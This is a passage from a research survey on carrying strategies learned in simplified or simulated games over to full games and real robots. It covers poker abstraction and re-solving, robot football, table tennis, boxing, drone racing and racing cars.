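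Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, prove a limit on how much a player can gain by deviating when strategies from a smaller game are used in the full one. They match each decision point in the full game with one in the smaller game and measure how much the two differ in payoffs and in the probabilities of what happens next. If no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating in the smaller game, then in the full game no player can gain more than that amount plus a weighted sum of the differences. The result holds for any number of players and does not require a zero-sum game.

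However, calculating the sum requires the finished strategy and the best response to it, and developers use abstraction because they cannot compute a best response in the full game. Kroer and Sandholm also derive bounds that do not need the best response, but these bounds restrict which points the abstraction can merge. Roughly, the merged points may differ in chance events such as the deal, but the players' own moves must lead to them with the same probabilities. The best abstraction methods in practice do not meet this condition.

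The paper shows by example that some such condition is necessary, because accurate payoffs are not enough if the simulation hides a distinction that matters. In a small zero-sum game, one player should go left at one decision point and right at another. A smaller version of the game merges the two points but keeps every payoff exactly right. The player can no longer tell the points apart, so they choose at random and average 1/2 less per game than they could have, in a game whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

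### Losing more than a player who always folds

In full no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute a best response to a program's strategy. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple attacker, called local best response, that plays hands against the program. Its average winnings cannot exceed those of a perfect attacker, so they give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The attacker starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose its own action, it assumes that neither side will bet again. If it faces no bet and is considering a bet of $a$ chips, the expected gain is

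$$U(a)=f\cdot\text{pot}+(1-f)\,[\,w(\text{pot}+a)-(1-w)a\,],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. With 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 100, f = 0.4 and w = 0.45, the gain is 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61 chips. The attacker compares this with the gain from its other options and takes the best.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs that used card abstraction and one large program that did not, but was limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. The table gives the attacker's winnings in big blinds per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker bet only in the last two rounds, since it tends to bet too much too early.

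| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Attacker can also bet the pot or everything | Attacker has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| No card abstraction | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

Against a worst-case opponent, all four programs with card abstraction lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, the average of the two blinds.

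Matches between programs did not reveal this. Slumbot finished second in the 2016 competition and lost to the winner by only about 0.012 big blinds per hand. The leading programs were all built in the same way, so none was likely to exploit the weaknesses they shared. Act1 finished behind Slumbot but was less exploitable, so even the order of the programs differed between matches and the worst case. KataGo's record in Go was similarly misleading.

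Most of the loss came from card abstraction. The attacker already won heavily with pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' own abstractions almost always included, so those bets needed no translation. Without card abstraction, the losses came from bet sizes instead. Even a perfect attacker limited to the large program's four actions could win only 0.09 big blinds per hand, but local best response won 2.40 using other bet sizes. Randomly translating each unfamiliar bet to one of the nearest known sizes reduced this to 1.98. Because memory was limited, using more of it for cards left less for bets.

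These are worst cases because the attacker could look up what the program would do with every possible hand. A human opponent would have to infer this from play, which could take very many hands.

### Re-solving the hand during play

The next programs stopped relying on a fixed solution. Once a hand is under way, many of the original possibilities are gone, so a program can solve what remains in more detail. A chess program does something similar when it searches from the current position, but the hidden cards in poker make this much harder.

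Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, use the example of a player who holds two kings to explain why a poker program can't solve only for the hand it holds. If it did, the simulated opponent would in effect know about the kings and play accordingly. The program must instead work out a strategy for every hand that either player could hold given the public cards and the betting. In hold'em there are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards.

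The new solution must also fit the earlier one. If the program assumes that the opponent reached this point with the hands the earlier solution predicted, an opponent who arrives with different hands can take advantage. To prevent this, the program records how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand under the earlier solution. When it solves the rest of the hand, it gives the simulated opponent an extra choice at the start between playing on and taking the recorded amount. The new strategy then has to keep the opponent's expected winnings from exceeding those amounts, so re-solving does not create a new weakness.

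DeepStack repeats this before every action, a method called continual re-solving. It searches a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth where the search stops. It considers only a few bet sizes for itself, but it starts each search from the real number of chips in the pot, so it does not have to translate the opponent's bets. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes it as the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. In 2016, DeepStack played about 45,000 hands against 33 professionals and won by an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand.

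Libratus still started from a solved abstraction. In the later betting rounds, it re-solved the rest of the hand in finer detail, using the opponent's exact bet size. Its developers also had it add bet sizes to the abstraction overnight, based on the bets its opponents had been using. Kroer and Sandholm note that it beat four top professionals. The match in January 2017 lasted 120,000 hands, and Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand.

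Pluribus took a similar approach to six-player poker, where playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that a player won't lose on average. It computed its starting strategy by playing against copies of itself. When it looked ahead during a hand, it let each player choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, so that its plan did not depend on a single guess about how the others would play. In 2019 it won about 0.05 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. The standard error was about half that. This result is weaker evidence than the Libratus match.

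The results against professionals show that strategies from simplified poker can work against strong players who did not help to train them, but they do not measure how much those strategies could lose to a perfect opponent. There is some evidence about this worst case for DeepStack. Local best response, which had won more than 3 big blinds per hand from earlier programs, lost more than 0.35 per hand to DeepStack. This does not rule out a winning attack, because local best response also lost 0.54 per hand to the large program with four actions, from which a perfect attacker with the same actions would have won 0.09.

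### Learning what to leave out

Re-solving still requires abstraction, because the rest of a hand can be too large to solve in full. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for better ways to decide which hands to treat alike.

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual methods of grouping hands discard too much information, because they consider only how likely a hand is to win from the current point on and ignore how it developed. By the last betting round of limit hold'em, there are about 2.4 billion different hands, counting hands that differ only by a swap of suits as one. The usual methods can distinguish at most 20,687 kinds. Also taking earlier rounds into account raises that number to about 639 million.

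They tested this in a smaller game with 40 cards and three betting rounds. Strategies that used the history of each hand were almost as hard to exploit as strategies that lost no card information, and strategies that ignored the history were clearly worse. This held whether the simulated opponent played without simplification or both sides used the same abstraction. The researchers describe cases in which more detail hurts as rare, whereas Waugh and colleagues expected them to be common in large games. Neither team could measure how common they are in full hold'em, so the question remains open.

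Li and Huang group hands by how they perform in play. Their method runs CFR on the unsimplified game for a few rounds, records what each hand earns at every decision point, and groups hands with similar results. This works because CFR ranks hands accurately long before it produces a good strategy for playing them. After 10 rounds, the ranking of hands had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000 rounds.

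The records can also reflect value that a hand's chance of winning does not. Suppose three of the public cards are hearts and a player holds the ace of hearts and a low spade. The hand is weak, but the player knows that the opponent cannot have the best possible flush (five cards of one suit), so the player can bluff more often. Grouping hands by chance of winning would put this one with other weak hands that are worse for bluffing.

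In a poker variant with two sets of public cards, the method cut exploitability by 80 per cent with 200 buckets and 10 rounds of CFR. In ordinary hold'em, also with 200 buckets, it did 7 per cent worse after 10 rounds than grouping hands by chance of winning, but 24 per cent better after 500. The method needs the whole unsimplified game in memory, which limited the tests to the ends of hands. The paper suggests using it for re-solving during play, where the program faces games of about this size.

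*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), by the same two authors, tries to do without a solver at this stage. The language model GPT-5.5 reads the rules, proposes features such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and scores every hand on them. An ordinary clustering program then forms the buckets. In two hold'em situations with one public card to come, play based on these buckets was 62 per cent less exploitable than play based on average hand strength when there were 100 buckets, but 28 per cent more exploitable when there were 20. With 50 buckets, a method that calculates how each possible last card would change the hand did better than both. The language model also beat a simple ranking in a game invented for the test, so it was not just repeating published poker advice. Two smaller language models did much worse in the poker tests.

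All of these methods start from known rules. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, instead learns a simplified model of a game from records of play, then re-solves inside that model as it plays. They tested it in versions of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes without seeing each other's bids. LAMIR won between 54 and 80 per cent of its games against policies that had learned by self-play and did not look ahead. In small games, where they could calculate exploitability, LAMIR was less exploitable than the self-play policy trained alongside it, as long as its model distinguished enough situations. For the large versions, they had only win rates. LAMIR cannot yet play poker because it cannot handle chance events such as the deal of a card.

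## Robot football and table games: from simulated to real bodies

A robot that decides to shoot may miss the ball or fall over first, whereas a poker program's bet is carried out exactly. The robot's designers also cannot write down the physics of its world as exactly as the rules of a card game. Robot games therefore add the physics gap to the opponent gap. Success is harder to interpret too, because a robot can win through good movement alone.

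In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall to play one-against-one football on a pitch 5 metres by 4. They did all the training in simulation, then ran the finished policy unchanged on real robots.

### Getting up before playing

The policy sends target angles to the robot's 20 joints forty times a second. An untrained policy makes the robot fall over almost at once, so self-play from scratch starts with two robots lying on the ground. When the team rewarded only goals, the robots learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the team added a penalty for lying down and small rewards for walking, the robots stood up but did nothing else.

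The team therefore began by training two separate policies. One learned to get up, guided by key poses from the robot's pre-programmed routine. The other learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over and stayed down.

A new policy then learned from both of them, a process called distillation. It imitated the scoring policy while the robot was upright and the get-up policy while it was on the ground. In each case, training maximized

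$$(1-\lambda)\,Q-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{skill}}),$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward and KL measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the skill. At λ = 1 the new policy simply copies the skill, and at λ = 0 it pursues only the reward. The training program moved λ towards 0 once the expected reward passed a threshold, so the skills gave the policy a start without limiting what it could become.

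During this stage the robot also played against earlier versions of itself. The pool of opponents held only the first quarter of the saved versions, plus an untrained one, so that the opponents improved slowly. With all the saved versions in the pool, training became unstable and the final policy was worse. In simulation, the team tested each policy against the same six opponents. Self-play did slightly better than training directly against those six, although one of them had been trained with the full method.

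### Fitting the simulator and varying it

To make the simulated robot behave like the real one, the team began with system identification. They attached a known load to a motor, commanded it to swing back and forth at varying speeds, and recorded the angle of the joint. They then adjusted five numbers in the simulated motor, such as its friction and maximum torque, until it followed the same path. A typical way to write this is

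$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_t\left(x_t^{\text{real}}-x_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\right)^2,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the adjustable numbers and $x_t$ is the position at time $t$ under the same commands.

This gives a single best guess, which is never exactly right and becomes worse as the robot wears out. Domain randomization instead trains the policy on many guesses at once:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right].$$

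Here $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $p$ is the range of settings the designers chose. At the start of each practice game, the football simulator drew new settings and kept them until the end. It varied the floor's friction, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees and delayed the policy's observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds. It also attached a mass of up to 0.5 kilograms somewhere on the torso of the 3.5-kilogram robot.

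The simulator also gave the robot a brief random push every one to three seconds. A robot that has practised recovering from pushes can recover from other disturbances, including ones that were not simulated. Policies trained with neither randomization nor pushes fell every step or two on the real robot and could not score. The team removed both at once, so the test did not measure how much each contributed.

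Fast control also helped transfer. The policy only sets target angles, and a controller in each motor keeps rapidly correcting the joint towards its target, which hides much of the difference between the simulated and real motors. Transfer failed when the team let the policy set the motor current directly.

The team used motion capture to locate the ball and both robots, with 14 cameras around the pitch tracking reflective markers. The policy therefore received nearly the same information on the real robots as in simulation, which made transfer easier. But the robots did not have to find the ball and the opponent with a camera on a moving head, a problem on which the team reports only early work.

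Some problems appeared only on the hardware. Leaning forward made the simulated robot faster but often made the real one fall, and hard kicks broke gears in the knees. The team added a reward for staying upright and a penalty for high torque in the knees. The team had also assumed that the motors always deliver the requested torque. Real motors don't when the battery is weakening, so each charge lasted for only 5 to 10 minutes of play.

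Ramachandran and colleagues got a different result with KLASK, the magnetic table game. Their first policy trained with both domain randomization and idealized motors, and it failed on the real table. They then added to the simulator a neural network that predicts the striker's next velocity from the last ten commands and velocities, which cover about a fifth of a second. With this motor model, the policy transferred even without randomization. The paper gives the length of the motor recording as 12.5 minutes in the main text and 23 minutes in the appendix.

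The team concluded that precise system identification mattered more for their robot than broad randomization. But the ranges they list cover friction, bounce and the mass of the ball, not the motor. Randomization can prepare a policy for the real world only if some of the simulated worlds resemble it in the respect that matters.

Suppose a striker moves at 0.5 metres per second and must stop before it hits a wall, but the real motor reacts 50 milliseconds late. The striker travels 2.5 centimetres before it starts to brake. A policy trained without any delay will therefore brake 2.5 centimetres too late, however many different balls it has practised with. If training varied the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds, a policy that cannot tell which delay it faces must allow for 5 centimetres, so on the real table it stops 2.5 centimetres short. The training range has to include the real delay without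 being so wide that the policy becomes overcautious. A policy can partly avoid this trade-off if it receives enough recent history to estimate the delay, which is partly why the football policy received the last five readings from the robot's body.

### What transferred in the football

To measure how much performance dropped from simulation to reality, Haarnoja and colleagues had a simulated robot and a real one each try 50 times to get up from the ground and score within ten seconds. The simulated robot scored 35 times and the real one 29 times, though the real robot got up and kicked the ball in every attempt. With so few attempts, the difference of 12 percentage points could be due to chance, and the results are consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of about 30 points.

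The team also compared individual movements with the scripted controllers available for this robot. They had tuned the scripted walking and turning on the real robot, but the scripted kick and get-up routine had no settings to tune.

| Movement | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (metres per second) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning (degrees per second) | 41 | 163 | 183 |
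| Getting up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed, standing kick (metres per second) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

With a run-up, the learned kick reached 2.77 metres per second on the real robot. In walking, turning and getting up, the learned policy's advantage over the scripts was far larger than any performance it lost in moving from simulation to the real robot. It walked slightly faster on the real robot than in simulation.

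These figures all concern movement, and the evidence for strategy is weaker. In matches between real robots, the team saw players stay between the attacker and their own goal and shield the ball with their bodies. In separate tests with a motionless opponent, the robot took the opponent's position into account. Some of these tactics clearly transferred to the real robots. But the team compared the win rates of different training methods only in simulation, so it is unknown whether the strategy that wins there also wins more often on the real pitch.

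### A simulation without legs

One way to test strategy by itself is to leave movement to software that already works. Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, trained pairs of football robots in a simulation that left out their legs and treated each robot as a rectangle that moved exactly as commanded. The ball slowed at a fixed rate. This simulation ran 30 times as fast as a detailed one.

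The real robots were NAO humanoids running software from B-Human, a successful team in the annual RoboCup competition. That software found the ball, estimated the robot's position and handled walking. The learned policy controlled only where the robot moved and turned, and when it kicked or stood still. Both robots used the same policy and trained together, a cooperative form of self-play.

The version that worked best was realistic in some ways and deliberately unrealistic in others. Labiosa and Hanna matched the simulated walking speed to the real one and added random errors to what happens when a robot pushes the ball. They also made the robots about four times their real size, halved the size of the goal, and let robots kick instantly, although a real kick takes about a second. They then undid some of these choices one at a time and tested the resulting policies on the real robots. Each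 pair tried to score on an empty field and against a motionless defender, with ten attempts from each of three starting layouts in each case.

| Training simulation | Goals on the empty field | Goals with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Simulated robots move too fast | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Simulated robots have realistic size | 10 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| No random errors in ball contact | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

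The random errors mattered most. Without them, pushing the ball was perfectly reliable in the simulation, so the robots learned to push it all the way to the goal and rarely kicked. Real pushes send the ball in unpredictable directions. The simulation had to make pushing unreliable enough that kicking was the better choice, but it did not need an accurate model of how a robot's foot meets a ball.

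Realistic robot size did harm by making a good strategy harder to find, whereas extra detail in Leduc poker did harm when the simulated opponent could not see as much as a real one. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that too much realism makes the game so hard to learn that the robots rarely reach situations in which cooperation helps, so they learn to play alone. Oversized robots can touch the ball from farther away and probably also learn to keep their distance from other robots.

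Since the walking and vision software stayed the same, the differences in the table come from the policies' learned decisions. Goals ranged from 17 to 50 out of 60, which is good evidence that strategy learned in a very crude simulation can carry over to real robots. However, the learned policy did not beat B-Human's hand-written strategy in a detailed simulator. It scored in 88 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 91 per cent for B-Human's strategy, which also scored sooner from all six starting layouts.

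The test also did not include the opponent gap, because each robot's partner was a copy of itself and the defender never moved. Labiosa and Hanna name matches against other teams as the next step. The hardware for such a test exists. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstration matches with eleven humanoids on each side.

### Actions that take unequal time

A simplified simulation can also get the timing wrong, which matters more when several robots act at once. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained robot cars that carry blocks and folding ramps. In their competitive game, two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but there is only enough material for one. The teams took turns learning, and whenever one team was winning often enough, its policy stayed fixed until the other had learned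 to counter it.

In the fast training simulator, every car finishes its action at the same moment. A real car needs about a second to move one block length from rest, less if already rolling, and more if it has to turn. Some cars are therefore still finishing one action when others start their next, and the group soon reaches arrangements that never occurred in training.

To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues ran the trained policy in a slower, more realistic simulator where actions take different amounts of time. They recorded the situations that arose, then retrained the policy in the fast simulator, using some of these situations as starting points. Using just fifteen was enough to make a difference. They compared this method with randomly replacing 30 per cent of the cars' actions with a stop. The table gives success rates in both simulators, including those for a cooperative task in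 which the cars built letters out of blocks.

| Training | Letters, fast simulator | Letters, realistic simulator | Competition, fast simulator | Competition, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 47% | 73% | 43% |
| With randomization | 90% | 50% | 73% | 47% |
| With recorded starting points | 98% | 67% | 76% | 53% |
| With both | 99% | 77% | 72% | 67% |

Both sides of this comparison are simulated, although the paper calls it a comparison of simulation with reality. Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from only 30 runs. Still, the drop from 97 to 47 per cent is large, and it came mainly from changing how actions take time, while the cars' task stayed the same.

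For the competition, the success rate counts wins by either team, so it measures how often anyone finishes building. An increase from 43 to 67 per cent means that fewer games ended without a winner, not that either team had a better strategy. A team that became very good at obstructing its rival could even lower the rate.

The cars learned to obstruct their opponents by driving into the other team's area and raising a block to stop them from finishing. Zhao and colleagues observed this in both simulators and with the physical cars. The cars also learned to take a block out of the rival's structure and use it. The blocking clearly shows a strategic idea working on real machines, though Zhao and colleagues do not report how often it succeeded. The recorded starting points teach a car to recover from unfamiliar arrangements, but all actions still take the same time in the fast simulator, so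 the car never learns to plan around a slow turn or to get somewhere first.

### Strategy on top of fixed movements

Several recent projects train movement first, then use self-play only to learn which movement to choose. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with four-legged robots. Five times a second, a strategy policy chooses whether to walk, dribble, kick or stop, and in which of eight directions. Separating movement from strategy helped the robots learn basic play. In simulation, the two-layer system beat a motionless opponent in 98 per cent of games, compared with 38 per cent for a single policy that controlled the joints directly.

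Attackers and defenders then trained in turn against pools of each other's earlier versions. The final pair of attackers won 89 per cent of simulated games against a defender that simply chased the ball. This fell to 69 per cent when the attackers started from a wider area than in training, so even in simulation the strategy depended partly on familiar positions.

On the real pitch, the robots located themselves and the ball with laser scanners on their backs, without motion capture. Two attackers passed the ball and scored against the ball-chasing defender. In another game, a robot passed to a human teammate and the move ended in a goal. In one-against-one games, an attacker bounced the ball off a wall into the goal, which works only if the real ball rebounds roughly as the simulated one does. These are selected examples, and the win rates all come from simulation, so we know that the robots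 can carry out such plans in reality but not how often the plans work.

In boxing, strategy is even harder to separate from movement, because a boxer with poor balance loses however good its tactics are. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained humanoids to reproduce about 30 minutes of movements derived from recordings of professional boxers. They compressed these movements into a code of 32 numbers. During self-play, the strategy policy chooses a code, and a fixed network turns it into commands for the robot's 29 joints. Each boxer trains one policy to beat its current opponent and another to imitate the average of its own past play.

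In simulation, this boxer won every bout against one that learned by self-play to control its joints directly, and 92.5 per cent against a version of that boxer that also earned rewards for human-like movement. But a bout ends when anything other than a robot's feet touches the ground, so better balance could explain most of these wins. Bouts against boxers that used the same movement code but a different form of self-play are a fairer test of strategy. This boxer won 76 per cent of bouts against one that had trained only against its opponent's latest version, and 69 per cent against one that had trained against a pool of earlier versions.

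Yin and colleagues also had two real humanoids box each other, using motion capture to track their positions. The robots stayed stable while exchanging blows, which is a demanding test of movement. But the team gives no win rates for real bouts, so the strategic advantage has been shown only in simulation.

Table tennis has produced the most impressive movement by real robots. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls that people threw to it and kept up a 106-shot rally with a person. A long rally requires excellent control, but not placing the ball where the opponent cannot reach it. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports a much stronger competitive result. The company's robot Ace beat seven ranked professionals under official rules between February and April 2026. Even these wins do not show how much of Ace's success came from choosing good shots and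 how much from hitting them well.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, designed a humanoid system to make this separation. They first taught it to hit the ball to any requested spot on the table. Two simulated robots then played rallies, both aiming at random spots, to learn to return balls hit by another player. This improved their accuracy more than the same amount of extra practice with machine-served balls. The team then froze all movement skills and used self-play only to learn which of nine regions to aim for.

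In simulation, the learned strategy won 89 per cent of points against a player that always aimed for the centre, 82 per cent against one that aimed at random, and 73 per cent against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. All the players were humanoids with the same build and strokes, and they moved in the same way, so these differences must come from the choice of target. However, a person has a different reach and footwork, and may find other shots difficult.

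The real robot played three games to 11 against one recreational player and won them 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. It used the learned strategy in every game, so the results do not show how much the strategy helped. A robot that only returns most balls can beat a recreational player who makes mistakes. It is also unclear how precisely the real robot could follow its strategy. The centres of neighbouring target regions are 35 to 45 centimetres apart. In simulation, the ball landed 15 centimetres from its target on average, which is close enough to tell the regions apart. On the real table, the team counted a shot as accurate if it landed within 45 centimetres of its target, so a shot counted as accurate could land in the middle of the wrong region.

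A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the learned strategy helps the robot win. The same person would play the same robot, which would use the learned strategy in some games and choose targets at random in others. The robot won 33 of its 52 points, or 63 per cent. If it would have won 50 per cent with random targets, the team would need about 220 points, or roughly 13 games, with each strategy to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

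## Racing and air combat: fast contests between vehicles

A vehicle fast enough to take the lead at the start of a race and keep it may need no strategy. In 2023, researchers in Zurich reported a drone that beat champion human pilots in head-to-head races, although it had learned to fly the track without an opponent. Geles and colleagues point out that the drone led from start to finish in every race it completed, so it hardly had to deal with its opponent.

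Solo training fails when several drones share the track. Geles and colleagues put four copies of a solo-trained policy into one simulated race. All four chose the same line and had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. The team therefore trained drones to race in groups, then flew them on a real track against a champion.

### A rough model of the air and a cautious reward

The simulator models each drone's motors, drag and rotation in detail, with corrections based on real flight data. It models the air between drones much more roughly. A flying drone pushes air downwards, and this downwash disturbs any drone that passes underneath. At every step, the simulator releases 96 particles beneath each rotor at a speed of

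$$v=\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}},$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ is the density of the air and $A$ is the area that the propellers sweep. For the team's 220-gram drones, this gives about 7 metres per second in a hover and 18 at full thrust. The particles then spread out and slow down, and the simulator uses them to estimate the wind on nearby drones.

The team calls this a very coarse approximation, but it changed what the drones learned. In one test, two drones flew in circles, one half a metre above the other, and the lower one had learned to hold a steady speed. When trained without downwash, the lower drone dropped back and its height varied, but when trained with it, the drone sped up until it was ahead of the disturbed air and kept its height. The drones only needed to learn to avoid the air below a rival, much as Labiosa and Hanna's football robots only needed to learn that pushing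 a ball is unreliable.

A drone's reward is one point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating fast. The drone also loses points for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone, and gets a bonus at each step for its race position, worth 0.01 for first place and 0.0025 for fourth. A collision subtracts slightly more than one point and usually ends the race for the drones involved.

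With these numbers, crashing reduces the drone's total reward far more than losing does. The drone acts 50 times a second, so at 15 metres per second it earns 0.3 points per step. Training discounts each later step by a factor of 0.985, so the drone's future progress is worth about 0.3/0.015 = 20 points. Holding first place instead of last is worth only 0.0075/0.015 = 0.5 points. Unless passing also lets the drone fly faster, it should risk a crash to move from last place to first only when the chance of crashing is below about 2 per cent. A pilot who cares only about winning should accept a much larger risk.

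### Comparing training partners

Geles and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training partners. One policy trained alone. Four others trained together, each learning separately from the same races. A third method was fictitious self-play, in which the learner raced earlier versions of itself.

Their main method was a league that drew opponents from the learner's own history 75 per cent of the time. The training program saved a version of the learner every 100 rounds, about 55 in all, and picked the $k$-th version with a probability proportional to $k^{0.9}$. By the end of training, the newest version was about 37 times as likely to be picked as the oldest. The other opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four had trained alone and flew fast without giving way. The other sixteen were saved at different stages from a group of four policies that had trained together, and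 they flew a variety of racing lines.

The team then mixed policies from all the methods in 1,000 different line-ups and ran each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. They also raced each policy against copies of itself.

| Training | Average lap in mixed races | Race completed against three copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | most crash at the first gate |
| Four policies together | 5.02 s | about 60% |
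| Own earlier versions | 5.06 s | about 90% |
| League | 4.96 s | about 90% |

In the mixed races, the league policies completed more of the distance than any others, and their laps were only 0.03 seconds slower than those of the policies trained alone. Policies trained against their own earlier versions completed about 80 per cent of the distance. Most crashes were between drones rather than into gates or walls.

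The policies trained together did badly against copies of themselves because each had come to rely on the others flying lines that complemented its own. Racing against past versions prevented this reliance, because a past version usually flies much the same line as the learner.

The mixed races gave the league an advantage, however. The other drones included policies trained alone and policies trained together, and the league had practised against both kinds. The policies trained on their own history had practised against neither. Some of the league's lead may therefore come from familiarity with the test opponents rather than a general ability to race unfamiliar ones. Races with more than four copies are better evidence, because no policy had trained with that many drones. In those races the league policy performed better than the one trained only on its own history, although with eight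 drones it completed just 56 per cent of the race.

Training with varied opponents was also not enough by itself. One component of the policy's network combines observations of any number of rivals, in any order. When the team replaced this component with a plain list of positions and speeds, the league-trained policy crashed into gates more often than into other drones.

### Racing a champion

The real races were three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. The Swiss champion, Marvin Schaepper, flew an identical drone. "Completion" is the average share of the 21 gate passes that a drone made before it crashed or finished.

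| Format | Races | Learned policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on the track | 13 for the policy, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

Schaepper finished ahead of a learned drone in only one race, in which two of the three drones had collided with each other. Over their twelve starts in that format, the three drones missed 8.33 per cent of the distance, equal to one drone missing one full race, so that collision could account for all of the missed distance.

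Schaepper's crashes had more to do with racing an opponent than with his flying. He never crashed when flying alone, and his best lap with a flying start took 5.19 seconds, close to the policy's 5.10. The gap was much larger from a standing start, where his best first lap alone took 6.63 seconds, compared with 5.54 for the policy. He therefore tended to fall behind early, and he told the team that this forces a pilot to take riskier lines to catch up. Taking that risk can be sensible for someone who has to win, but the policy's reward made it a bad choice for the policy, so the two had partly different objectives.

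The races are good evidence that the drones' ability to avoid one another transferred from simulation to real flight. They are weaker evidence that racing strategy transferred, because a drone that is ahead of the human has few strategic decisions to make. The team saw several successful overtakes but calls them infrequent, since all the drones flew close to the fastest possible line. The team reports real races only for the league policy, so the league's advantage over other training methods has been shown only in simulation.

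The test was also limited to one human pilot, nine races against him and one track, on which the policy had trained. Motion capture let the policy track the drones behind it, whereas Schaepper saw only the view from his drone's camera. He found it hard to plan a pass when several drones flew close together ahead of him.

### Rewarding the win

Pasumarti and colleagues trained two drones to race each other, with a reward that depended much more on the opponent. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It earned nothing for getting closer to a gate. The drones had separate policies that were trained jointly, rather than one policy racing copies of itself.

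The usual reward for progress can prevent a drone from finding a good route. On tracks where an obstacle forced drones to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it, drones trained alone with this reward never finished a simulated three-lap run. Drones rewarded for being ahead learned to fly around the obstacles. Across four simulated tracks and three kinds of opponent, they won an average of 91 per cent of races.

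They also flew differently depending on the state of the race. Against an active rival, the drone reached 9.9 metres per second and averaged 5.9. After the rival had crashed, it reached 8.7 and averaged 5.3. Slowing down was sensible, because the drone could now lose the remaining points for being first only by crashing. Geles and colleagues report that their drones instead kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. This difference fits the rewards used, since theirs gave much less weight to race position.

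In one clearly strategic manoeuvre on real drones, a drone with a slight lead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival to the outside and into the frame. The drone flew a safer line when its opponent had already crashed. This shows that a blocking move learned in simulation can work on real hardware, but it is a single example.

The competitive policy's average speed also changed less between simulation and the real track, by 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone on progress. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a constantly changing opponent acts like domain randomization by pushing the drone into many unusual situations. They did not test this, and each real comparison rests on three races. The draws against an unfamiliar weak drone, described earlier, show that a smaller physics gap does not remove the opponent gap.

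### Teams of small cars

*Dynamic Multi-Team Racing* (Werner, Seyde and colleagues, 2023) reported real races in which the learned cars were no faster than one of the teams they faced. Each race was five laps between two teams of two 1/10-scale cars, and the team whose car finished first won.

The simulator used a simple model of a car's motion, corrected with measurements of how the real tyres slipped and how the real motor accelerated. When cars touched, it switched to a cruder model that treated contact like a spring. To vary the tyres in training, the team fitted a statistical model to the measurements and drew new tyres from the model's plausible range, rather than choosing a range by hand. The simulated tyres therefore varied more where the measurements left more uncertainty, which is a way to make randomization wide enough without making the policy too cautious.

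One part of the policy chose where each car should go next, and another handled steering and speed. Both learned by racing against a mix of past versions of the policy and scripted cars that followed a line. The scripted cars were meant to keep the policy from learning habits that worked only against copies of itself.

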